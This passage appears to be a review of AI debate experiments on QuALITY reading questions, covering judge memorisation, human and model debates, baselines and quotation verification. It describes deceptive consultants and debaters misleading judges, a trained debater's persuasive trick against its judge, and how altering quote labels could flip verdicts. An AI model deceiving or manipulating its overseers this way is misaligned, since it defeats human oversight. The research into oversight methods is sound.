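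Even after repeated training on a story, a model can pick the right option while misdescribing the plot, which is another reason not to treat a correct answer as strong evidence that the model remembers the story. Atmakuru and Goyal took the reasoning that their models wrote before answering correctly and had another model check each sentence against the story. Between 44% and 55% of the sentences contained something false.

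Comparable closed-book scores for the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 do not seem to exist. Yang's dissertation, from March 2026, repeats the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 figures. Eltahir and colleagues' scores for three Google models also don't distinguish remembering a story from guessing based on the wording. A useful next test would give one model the same questions with and without the story's title and author. The cues in the options would be the same both times, so most of any difference in scores would have to come from memory or from what the title suggests.

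### What memory does to the debate gain

The earlier example of a judge that remembers a fifth of the answers extends to any share k. If the judge guesses blindly on the rest before the debate and scores a on them afterwards, then:

No-story baseline = k + (1 − k)/2

Accuracy after debate = k + (1 − k)a

Debate gain = (1 − k)(a − ½)

If a = 0.75, raising k from 0 to 0.4 raises accuracy after debate from 75% to 85%. The no-story baseline also rises, from 50% to 70%, so the gain from debate falls from 25 points to 15. The higher accuracy could therefore be mistaken for better judging. At k = 0.35, the highest estimate for GPT-4 above, the gain would be about 16 points.

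Memorization of the stories could mislead anyone comparing weak and strong judges, because larger models tend to remember more. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *REPLIQA*, found that the larger models in each family they tested did better on trivia questions without any reference text. If the same is true of these stories, the measured gain from debate will shrink as judges get larger, even if debate helps them all equally on stories they do not know.

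Gap recovered stays the same, as in the earlier example, only if the judge remembers the same answers in all three conditions and the remembered questions are no easier or harder than the others.

The second condition could easily fail, because a striking twist is both easy to remember and easy to prove with a quotation. In a hypothetical test, half the questions are easy, and judges score 90% on them after debate and 100% with the story. The other half are hard, and judges score 60% and 80%. If the judge remembers no answers, the averages are 75% and 90%, and debate recovers 62.5% of the gap. If the judge instead remembers 40% of all the answers, all to easy questions, the remaining questions are mostly hard, and the judge averages 65% on them after debate and 83% with the story. Debate then recovers only 45% of the gap, although it works as well on each type of question as before.

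Memories can also be wrong, as the errors in Atmakuru and Goyal's transcripts suggest. If the debate doesn't correct a judge's false memory, the gain shrinks by the same factor as for a true one, but accuracy also falls. If the debate does correct it, the gain grows. A judge that misremembers 10% of the answers starts at 45%, so if it reaches 75% after debate, it gains 30 points.

### Memories that only a quotation brings back

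The discussion so far assumes that the judge remembers the same answers with and without a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* makes the same assumption when it argues that a baseline in which judges answer the question directly controls for earlier exposure, so that any later improvement is due to the debate. But the judge may not recognise a story from the question alone. Some questions name the characters, such as the one printed in *L-Eval* about why Syme accepted the mission with Tate. Others are so vague that Yang and colleagues had to add a title and author before a model could tell what they were about. In either case, a quotation from the story in the debate may help the judge remember more than the question did.

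*One Thousand and One Pairs* notes that a model that fails a closed-book test may still benefit from having trained on the text when it is given that text to read. A no-story baseline near 50%, like the one Khan and colleagues measured for model judges, therefore does not rule out contamination.

The effect on the gain depends on how many memories the question brings back by itself. Let k be the share of answers the judge remembers after seeing quotations, and r the share it remembers from the question alone. The no-story baseline is now (1 + r)/2, and

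Debate gain = k + (1 − k)a − (1 + r)/2

With k = 0.4 and a = 0.75, the possibilities are:

| What the judge remembers | No-story baseline | After debate | Debate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, before or after the quotations | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 40% of the answers, all from the question alone | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| 40%, half of them from the question alone | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
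| 40%, all of them only after quotations | 50% | 85% | 35 points |

In the third case, when r = 2k(1 − a), the two distortions cancel and the gain is the same as with no memory at all. Contamination inflates the gain if the question alone brings back a smaller share of the memories than this, and reduces it if the share is larger. The break-even share falls as debate gets more effective. When a is 0.9, it is only a fifth of the memories.

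How often quotations trigger memories in practice is unknown, but Atmakuru and Goyal's test provides some indirect evidence. Its 150-token passages were about as long as a substantial quotation, and the models could not continue them before further training. Those models would probably not recall the next paragraph from a quotation, although they might still have a vague memory of the ending. Larger judges could behave differently.

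Yang and colleagues' results suggest that memory adds less once a model has good evidence. Training on the rewritten material raised Llama's accuracy by almost 17 points when it had no text, but by just over two points, from 60.35% to 62.60%, when search software supplied extracts from the texts. A debate judge sees much less of the story than those extracts contained, so memory could help the judge more.

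### Memory in debaters

Debaters have the text, so remembering the story at most helps them find a good passage sooner. But remembering the correct answer could make a debater argue less convincingly for the wrong one, which would help the judge.

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, deliberately contaminated a debater by training Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic benchmark. Its accuracy on an ordinary test of the same questions rose from 50% to 82%. In the debates, one model defends the official answer while the other proposes and defends an alternative, and the two then swap roles and debate the question again. The contaminated model won 46% of its debates against the original version of itself. Against DeepSeek V3, a much stronger model, it won 16%, compared with 17% before the training.

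Cao and Zhao concluded that debate exposes shallow memorisation. Their format already makes this result likely, because the defender is given the official answer and gains nothing from having memorised it. Against DeepSeek V3, the contaminated model won 26% of debates instead of 22% when defending official answers, and 6% instead of 12% when attacking them. This would fit a model that is worse at arguing against an answer it has learned. However, with 50 questions, the fall from 12% to 6% is a difference of three debates and may be due to chance.

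The contaminated model also served as a judge. It ranked four debaters in the same order as the original Llama and four of the five other judges did. This shows that contamination did not distort the comparison between debaters. Its effect on a debate gain, however, depends on how often the judge picks the correct answer with and without the debate. The experiment also did not involve hidden texts, so it provides little evidence about whether a QuALITY judge recognises quotations.

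### Unpublished texts and renamed characters

The surest way to avoid testing models on texts they have already read is to use texts that no model can have read. Monteiro and colleagues paid writers to write 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each about made-up people, places and events, with 89,770 questions. Models did badly on these questions without the documents. Removing the documents made little difference on TriviaQA, an older benchmark based on public sources, presumably because the models already knew the answers.

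This protection is temporary. Monteiro and colleagues published the collection in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025 to delay its use in training, and they treated the first part as possibly leaked once they had sent it to commercial models for testing. All five parts are now public and may be in the training data of newer models. The collection would also need to be adapted for debates. Its documents are much shorter than QuALITY's stories, and its questions come with no wrong options for a debater to defend. Most of the answers can be found in a single paragraph, so one quotation might settle the debate.

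Another approach is to alter existing stories. *Beyond Math* (2024) replaced characters' names with ones from a different culture, to prevent word-for-word recall while preserving the story's meaning. *XL²Bench* (2024) tried three changes to well-known fiction: translating it, replacing key details, and inserting a new short story as an extra chapter with its own questions. The inserted chapter is the strongest safeguard for those questions, since memorizing the original book would not help a model answer them.

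Renaming characters is easy, but the results can be hard to interpret. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a study of whether models notice insincere politeness, renamed the characters in 508 questions about 170 scenes. Its base model and three larger models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, while a version trained for the task lost nothing overall. The researchers describe this as sensitivity to names, because the models could still have recalled the stories from the remaining dialogue and plot. Names can also hint at a character's background or the genre, and a model may do worse simply without those hints.

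Changing the names in a story would suit debate experiments well. Researchers could run the debates once, then show judges either the original transcripts or copies with new names in the question, options and quotations. The arguments would be the same, so if the new names lowered accuracy after debate but didn't lower the no-story baseline by a similar amount, that would suggest the quotations had been helping judges recall the stories.

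No published debate experiment appears to have tried this or used unpublished stories. Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text tasks all came from existing datasets, including QuALITY, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) used QuALITY and three other public benchmarks. Human judges are the best available check for now, because few people will have read these stories and experimenters can ask them whether they have.

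## Human debates, first with a time limit and then with the story hidden

The earliest debate experiments on QuALITY used human judges and mostly human debaters, so contaminated models cannot explain their main results. Researchers based mainly at New York University ran three of them in 2022 and 2023. In the two from 2022, judges could look at the story for a limited time, and reading the debaters' arguments did not help them. In the 2023 experiment, judges saw only what the debaters quoted, and debate beat consultancy. The researchers also changed several other things between the 2022 and 2023 experiments, so hiding the story may not explain the different results.

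### Ninety seconds with the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for assigned answers. Each question had two options, the correct one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier annotators. A writer defended one option in at most 500 characters and selected one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each from the story as evidence. The writers did not know which answers were correct. They earned 10 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a correct answer and 50 cents for each they persuaded to choose a wrong one, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The two arguments about a question were independent, so neither responded to the other.

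The 194 judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some judges had only the story, some also had the snippets for both answers, and some had the arguments as well. They had unlimited time for the question and options, then 90 seconds with the whole story and any snippets or arguments, then 30 seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story. Three judges answered each question in each condition, and no judge saw the same question twice.

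Parrish and colleagues broke down the judges' accuracy by which earlier annotators had found the wrong option tempting:

| Who had found the wrong option tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and untimed annotators | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried annotators only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed annotators only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

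About half of the questions fall in the top row. The snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which is why Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate had not helped. Judges who saw both snippets and arguments still did 1 to 5 points better than judges who had only the story, so the debate gain, as defined earlier, was positive in every row.

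In the bottom row, the judges did worst with the options that only careful readers had found tempting. This is odd because these judges were in a hurry, so the options that had fooled other hurried readers should have fooled them most. Parrish and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

Lack of time does not seem to explain the result. In pilot rounds, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced almost the same accuracy, and the median judge who saw arguments answered after 57 seconds. Distrust may have contributed. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading, but these judges were no more or less accurate than the others. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, by about 1.2 points for every ten extra words, although the arguments for correct answers were no longer than those for wrong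 ones.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the main problem was the lack of rebuttal. A misleading argument may look sound until someone points out its flaws.

### Adding a rebuttal

To test this, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to attack the existing arguments. One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some passengers. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. The argument for the wrong answer is that the ship's worry about damaging its captives is a sign that its masters are bounty hunters. In the counter-argument, a writer responds that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship's explanation that its masters only want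 to question and examine the passengers.

The researchers tried out 32 freelance judges and kept the 16 who did best. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgement, again with the whole story available. They answered once after reading the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, they saw the same snippets without any arguments. They could also abstain. One payment scheme made this worthwhile when they were less than 60% confident, and another when they were less than 75% confident.

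| Judgements after the counter-arguments | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets only, abstain below 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Snippets and arguments, abstain below 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Snippets only, abstain below 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Snippets and arguments, abstain below 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

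Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Under the first payment scheme, judges with arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% afterwards. Poor writing does not seem to explain this. The researchers read all the arguments about four of the stories and rated them above 7 out of 10 on average, and most of the counter-arguments clearly addressed the opposing argument.

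Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions, though it might still help with highly technical ones. They thought this was partly because of the questions themselves. Some have one answer that the story plainly supports, but others require interpretation, such as judging the story's mood. On those, debaters can make a good case for either option without saying anything false, so a rebuttal has no falsehood to expose.

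### Practised debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The researchers took questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY-HARD, keeping only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly and that required more than a sentence or two of the story. They used the best distractor as the wrong option. Nobody could judge more than one question about the same story, because following one debate would reveal part of the plot.

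The two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could contain 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotes, so one round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. The judge saw neither debater's speech until both were finished, since dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay could have given them away. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, commented or asked questions, and decided whether to continue. The judge's final score was

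Score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who answers 50–50 immediately scores −1. One who is 90% sure of the right answer after continuing twice scores −0.25, and one who is equally sure of the wrong answer scores −3.42. Without the charge for continuing, the debaters could eventually have quoted the whole story.

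| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point lead of human debate over human consultancy is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but only barely so after controlling for differences between judges (p = 0.0487). These figures imply about 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. One more wrong debate verdict would have raised the first p-value to about 0.06. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from zero to 21 points, so the results are consistent with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

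Judges also scored higher with debate. Judges of human consultancies would have scored higher, on average, by answering 50–50 at the start. They were right about three-quarters of the time, but they lost points for the extra rounds and lost many more when they were confident and wrong.

Michael and colleagues give a hand-picked example of how an opposing debater can help the judge. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the distractor is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The debater defending the distractor quoted Pashkov saying that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States", and the judge moved to 70% for that answer. The other debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car, and the judge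 finished at 99% for the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the distractor with the same remark, and the judge did not reach the correct answer.

The researchers did not assign sessions to the four conditions at random over the whole period. Human debates began in February 2023, but the researchers devised consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July. Participants therefore had more practice with debates than with consultancies, which may have favoured debate. But they judged the consultancies later, when they knew the stories' style and the scoring system better. Some judges were also members of the research team and knew what the experiment was testing.

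### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The story was hidden as before, and the judges came from the same group of people.

GPT-4 argued less well than the human debaters. It quoted an average of 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for people, and about a third of what it quoted was text it had already quoted. Judges also rated it much worse at answering its opponent's points.

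GPT-4 was also bad at deception, which made its consultancies easier to judge. When defending the wrong answer, human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). In their feedback sessions, participants advised one another to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, because it might reveal the correct answer even while arguing against it. Michael and colleagues suspected that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest had caused this weakness. If so, these results are weak evidence about how judges would cope with a model that was good at deception.

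Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because an oversight method should get better as the systems it oversees become more capable. But each change is only six points, and neither is statistically significant by itself.

### What changed between the experiments

| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study | Michael and colleagues |
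|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgement | Quotations only, with no time limit |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | As many as the judge wanted |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The same people as the debaters |
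| Debate compared with | The same snippets without arguments, and the story alone | The same snippets without arguments | A single consultant |
| Result for debate | 2 to 5 points below snippets alone | 2 to 3 points below snippets alone, not significant | 10 points above consultancy |

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their result differed. Their judges could not consult the story, so they had to pay attention to the debate. The judges could also ask questions, and the debaters had to expect further criticism until the judge was convinced. No experiment varied one of these features while holding the others fixed, so these reasons remain suggestions.

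The comparison conditions may matter more than any of the three. In the 2022 studies, the judges who saw only snippets already had quotations chosen by advocates for both answers, so those studies tested whether arguments add anything to evidence from both sides. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested whether two advocates are better than a single consultant, who has no reason to quote anything that supports the other answer. If the whole benefit of debate came from having each side pick its best quotations, debate would show no benefit in the 2022 comparison but would show one in the 2023 comparison, whether or not the judge could see the story.

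Some of Michael and colleagues' own evidence supports this explanation. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultancies revealed more of the story than debates did on average (5.8% against 3.5%), so the amount of text revealed was not the problem. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent could have refuted it but did not. They did not run the condition needed to separate the two explanations, in which judges would see both sides' quotations but no arguments or story.

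Hiding the story probably accounts for much of the difference in how far judges could improve, because judges who cannot see it start from much lower accuracy. With 90 seconds and no help, the 2022 judges were already right about two-thirds of the time. In the two-turn study, judges who had only snippets were right on about 81% of the questions they answered, while untimed annotators with the whole text score about 89% on QuALITY-HARD. This left little room for arguments to help and made a small benefit hard to detect.

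People with limited access to a story can still benefit from advice they cannot fully trust. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people time-limited QuALITY questions and let them chat with an unreliable language model. The participants did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the model. This does not contradict the 2022 debate studies, because there was no opposing debater and the comparison was with no help at all.

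Later experiments cast some doubt on two explanations, the number of rounds and the judge's questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges who could not see the story were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. But the debaters in both experiments were language models, and skilled people might make better use of an extra round or a pointed question from the judge. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

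Michael and colleagues also required every untimed annotator to agree on the answer to each question. This probably removed many of the open-ended questions that had caused problems for their predecessors, but not all of them, since their debaters still rated the two answers as equally defensible 10% of the time.

The GPT-4 sessions are the most direct evidence that hiding the story is not enough to put debate ahead of consultancy. The story was hidden, rounds were unlimited and judges could ask questions, yet debate did no better than consultancy. It did better only with human debaters, so their skill at arguing and deceiving seems to have mattered. Judges of GPT-4's debates were still right 78% of the time, far more often than if they had guessed, so hiding the story may be enough for debate to produce a large gain over no help.

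A cleaner test would show the same arguments to judges with and without the story. Parrish and colleagues came close to this in the pilot for their two-turn study, where judges first answered without the story or a time limit. Some judges saw arguments and snippets, and others saw only snippets. The researchers reported how long these judges took, which they needed to set the time limit in the main study, but not how often the judges were right.

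### The missing no-story baseline

Michael and colleagues did not measure how often their judges would have chosen the right answer from the question and options alone. They did record each judge's opening probabilities, which were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and took this as a sign that judges could almost never guess the answer. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) likewise gave 50% as the baseline for both debate and consultancy.

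Judges' opening probabilities are a poor substitute for testing their accuracy. The scoring formula used only the final probability, so judges had little reason to think hard about the first one. Someone who leans only 52–48 towards an answer may still choose correctly more than half of the time. The 60% that Khan and colleagues measured for people is a reasonable alternative assumption, although it comes from different judges and not exactly the same questions.

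| Assumed no-story baseline | Gain from human debate | Gain from human consultancy | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 points | 24 points | 80% |
| 60% | 24 points | 14 points | 74% |

The last column uses Michael and colleagues' estimate that a perfect judge would score about 92.5% because some questions are faulty. The debate gain is ten points smaller if the baseline is 60%, but debate leads consultancy by ten points with either baseline. In both cases, more than half of the gain also appeared with a single consultant, so only the rest can be credited to the opposing debater.

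### The case for hiding the story

Michael and colleagues defend hiding the story as closer to the problem that debate is meant to solve. A person supervising a much more knowledgeable system cannot skim the relevant knowledge in 90 seconds and has to rely on whatever the system reveals. They also point out that the debaters settled most questions by revealing only a few per cent of the text. If the same holds for larger bodies of knowledge, a judge could rule on questions about them without mastering them.

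Short stories also have a practical advantage. Their experiment is a form of sandwiching, in which researchers check whether an oversight method can raise non-experts to the level of experts who already know the answers. Such tests continually need judges who don't know the subject, but people learn a subject as they judge questions about it. With short stories, the researchers could keep using the same judge by moving on to a story the judge hadn't read. Michael calls reading comprehension a "proxy setting", adopted because repeatable tests of this kind are hard to devise.

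As Michael and colleagues acknowledge, the design imitates only a gap in knowledge, and a small one. The debaters' advantage is that they have read one short story. The judges also began without strong opinions, so the experiment does not show whether debate can correct a belief someone already holds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instead withholds no text from the judges and relies on its debater, Claude Opus 4.5, being more capable than they are, on the grounds that this also captures differences in abilities such as persuasion.

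GPT-4 had probably been exposed to the stories, but this did not worry Michael and colleagues because GPT-4 only argued and people did all the judging. They expected trouble once a language model was the judge, because debaters trained on the verdicts of a judge already exposed to the story would have little incentive to argue better. They suggested training such a judge to predict human verdicts instead of the correct answers, but were unsure whether this would fully solve the problem.

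## Language-model debaters and verified quotes

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's debates helped human judges no more than its consultancies did. Two other projects, published in 2023 and 2024, got better results from language models on QuALITY, and both also used models as judges. The judges could not see the stories, and software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

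### Anthropic's Hidden Passage QuALITY

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described experiments at Anthropic on the Hidden Passage QuALITY task. A debater model read the passage and wrote one argument for each of two answers. A judge model saw the question, the two answers and the two arguments, and chose an answer. Both models started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2.

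These debates had no rebuttals because, in earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan instead asked for a single opening statement that also addressed the most obvious objections. There was no limit on how much of the passage the debater could quote, but the amount it quoted stayed roughly constant during training.

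During training, the debater earned a reward for each argument based on how strongly the judge preferred that side, whether or not that side's answer was correct. The judge learned to predict the correct answers to 1,586 questions. For comparison, a "blind" judge trained on the same questions but saw only the question and the two answers. Radhakrishnan then tested both judges on 500 new questions.

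| Training steps | Judge with debate | Blind judge | Debate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

Each figure for the judge with debate averages over debaters of different strengths, so the rise mostly reflects a better judge. The blind judge did not improve on new questions, which suggests that the judge with debate had learned to read arguments and not just to recognise answers that look correct. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. When defending a wrong answer, the debater had learned to begin by admitting that the other answer might seem right at first glance. This worked on the judge until the judge was trained alongside the debater.

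A blind score of 67% is well above chance, and some of that margin may come from QuALITY's non-fiction. One transcript that Radhakrishnan published concerns the most "foolproof" way for an American president to conduct an affair. The correct answer is a 34-word description of a plan involving an aide's adjoining hotel room. The wrong answer is ten words long and says to get his wife's permission. A judge who had never seen the article could guess that the detailed plan came from it.

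### How Khan and colleagues chose their questions

Khan and colleagues ran a larger study with several models and with human judges. They wanted questions that were hard enough for a real contest but still had clear answers. They used only science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and each question had to meet five conditions:

1. Every untimed annotator chose the correct answer.
2. Fewer than half of the hurried annotators did.
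3. Every untimed annotator found the question answerable and unambiguous.
4. The untimed annotators' ratings of how much of the text a reader needs averaged at least 1.5.
5. The question writer's answer matched the answer that the annotators had settled on.

One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the best distractor. The main set for model judges had 400 questions, with at most five per story. Human judges could see only one question about each story. The researchers checked the human judges' questions by hand and removed any that did not work with two options, such as those where one option was "all of the above". This left 200 questions, 47 of which formed the final test.

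The filter's second condition may lower the no-story baseline, since hurried readers tend to miss questions whose wording misleads them. The first, third and fifth conditions raise the full-story baseline by removing questions on which careful readers disagree. Debate therefore has a wider gap to close than it would on an ordinary sample of QuALITY. The filter also removes many of the interpretive questions that Parrish and colleagues blamed for their null results. It is a reasonable way to test whether debate can work at all, but the results apply to questions with one clear answer that hurried readers tend to miss.

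### The main results

GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote the arguments, drafting 16 versions of each turn. A second model, without access to the story, estimated how likely each draft was to beat a dummy reply that asserted the other answer, and the highest-rated draft went into the transcript. This method, called best-of-16 sampling, selects for persuasiveness without using the correct answers. Consultants could write 300 words per turn, twice the debaters' limit.

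The researchers selected 21 human judges from 30 recruits, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They didn't select for accuracy because that would have meant using the correct answers. In the final test, the judges made 953 judgements without learning whether they were right.

| | No story | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
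| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not measured |

The debate gain is 28 points for both kinds of judge. With the unrounded debate score of 75.6%, the gap recovered for the model judge is

(75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 62%

The model scores in Khan and colleagues' headline comparison come from the 47 questions that people also judged. On the 400-question set, debate recovered about 60% of the gap, so the result does not depend on the smaller set.

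Debate beat consultancy by 22 points with the model judge and by 10 points with human judges. The difference with human judges was statistically significant both when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models (p = 0.048). Michael and colleagues also found a 10-point lead with human debaters. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that the models had become good enough at debating for results to start appearing.

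The scores with a consultant and with no help are easy to confuse. Quanta Magazine contrasted the model judge's 76% with 54% in "debate-free tests", but 54% is its score with a consultant. With no help, it scored 48%. The confusion would matter much more for human judges, who scored 78% with a consultant and 60% with no help.

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming repeated the experiment on 40 questions with the original code, for about $60. GPT-4-Turbo filled every role, and the debaters used their first draft instead of the best of 16. The judge got 16 questions right without the story, 33 after a debate and 34 with the story. It got 39 right when a consultant defended the correct answer, but only 13 when the consultant defended the wrong one, so it believed the consultant most of the time in both cases. These two scores average 65% (Fleming's figure of 57.5% appears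 to be an arithmetic error). The sample is small, but the gain from debate, more than 40 percentage points, is too large to attribute to chance.

### What the no-story scores can support

Khan and colleagues included the no-story baseline partly as a check for contamination. A judge model that had memorised the questions and answers should do well without any help, but theirs scored 48%, about the same as guessing.

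This makes it unlikely that the judge remembers many of the answers, but it could remember some without being noticed if the questions are misleading. Suppose a judge with no memory of the stories would score only 40% because the best distractor often looks better than the correct answer. If the judge also remembered 13% of the answers, it would score 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.40, or about 48%. The check would also miss any story that the judge recognises only from a quotation.

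Comparison with Anthropic's result shows how much the gain from debate depends on this baseline. Radhakrishnan's blind judge scored 67% on questions from the same dataset, which the prompt also described as ones that most hurried readers had missed. After debate, the two projects' judges were about equally accurate, at 73–78% and 76%. Almost all of the difference between a gain of 6 to 11 points and one of 28 therefore comes from the judges' accuracy without debate. The inclusion of non-fiction, the different judge models and Khan and colleagues' stricter filter could each explain part of that difference in baseline accuracy. Someone who saw only the two gains might conclude that one way of running debates was several times better than the other.

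The human baseline has a different weakness, in that the 60% comes from a separate experiment in January 2024. That experiment used 24 questions, none of them among the 47 test questions, because people could not answer the same question twice. The 28-point gain for human judges therefore compares scores on two different sets of questions.

The separate experiment collected 480 judgements, about 20 per question, but this does not make up for having so few questions. Suppose the share of people who guess correctly varies across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. The average over 24 questions then has a standard error of 30 ÷ √24, or about six points. The true baseline for questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 72%, so the debate gain could be anywhere from 16 to 40 points, even if the 88% were exact.

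There is some evidence that the batches were similar. Khan and colleagues ran several smaller experiments while developing their method, each with different questions, and human accuracy after ordinary debates stayed between 86% and 92%. The batches were therefore about equally hard to judge after a debate, but the baseline depends on how easy the questions were to guess, which these results don't measure.

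Khan and colleagues also didn't have people answer the questions with the full story in front of them. Instead, they used the 89% accuracy of Pang and colleagues' untimed annotators on QuALITY-HARD. They expected this to be a lower limit because their filter kept only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. Debate recovered 97% of the gap for human judges if 89% is right, but 70% if careful readers would have scored 100%.

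The comparison with consultancy has neither problem. People judged debates and consultancies on the same 47 questions, so debate's 10-point lead over consultancy is better established than its 28-point gain over no help.

### How the software verifies a quotation

Khan and colleagues adapted their quotation tool from the one at Anthropic. It works as follows:

1. The debater's instructions say to put special tags around every direct quotation.
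2. The software removes punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and from the story.
3. It searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string of text.
4. If it finds a match, it labels the quotation as verified. If not, it labels it as unverified.
5. The judge receives the labelled transcript, with instructions to trust only verified quotes. Text in ordinary quotation marks, without the tags, counts as unverified.

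Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. The debaters were warned in their instructions that judges would mark down unverified quotes, and were encouraged to point out when an opponent had not quoted anything.

A verified quote appears in the story, but it may not mean what the debater suggests. A debater could quote "he was a spy" from the sentence "nobody believed he was a spy", and the quote would be marked as verified. The judge would then depend on the other debater to supply the missing words.

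The label can also count against the correct answer. In another transcript that Radhakrishnan published, the question is where a man named Dan took a creature named Blote, who was looking for time machines. The correct answer is a prison. The debater defending it quoted Dan remarking, as they arrived, that this was where people "do time", followed by a description of a barred door. The software labelled this quotation as unverified. The Anthropic tool did this even for harmless copying errors, and such an error is the likely explanation here because the answer is correct. The other debater argued that Dan had taken Blote to a time-machine factory. In one of its verified quotes, Blote admires the machines' "bar-type construction". This is presumably a joke about Blote mistaking the cells for machines, but out of context it seems to support the wrong answer.

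A model judge may ignore the labels unless its instructions stress them. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by editing finished transcripts. They relabelled one debater's verified quotes as unverified, or removed the labels, and left the words unchanged. With their first instructions, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, so it believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. When they rewrote the instructions to stress the difference, accuracy was high if the wrong side's quotes were labelled unverified and low if the correct side's were. A judge should use the labels this way, but it also means that changing only the labels could reverse many verdicts.

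### Argument or the delivery of evidence

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) later used the same hidden-story setup and wrote in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* that it makes the judge decide "solely based on the quality of the arguments". Khan and colleagues' own experiments cast doubt on this.

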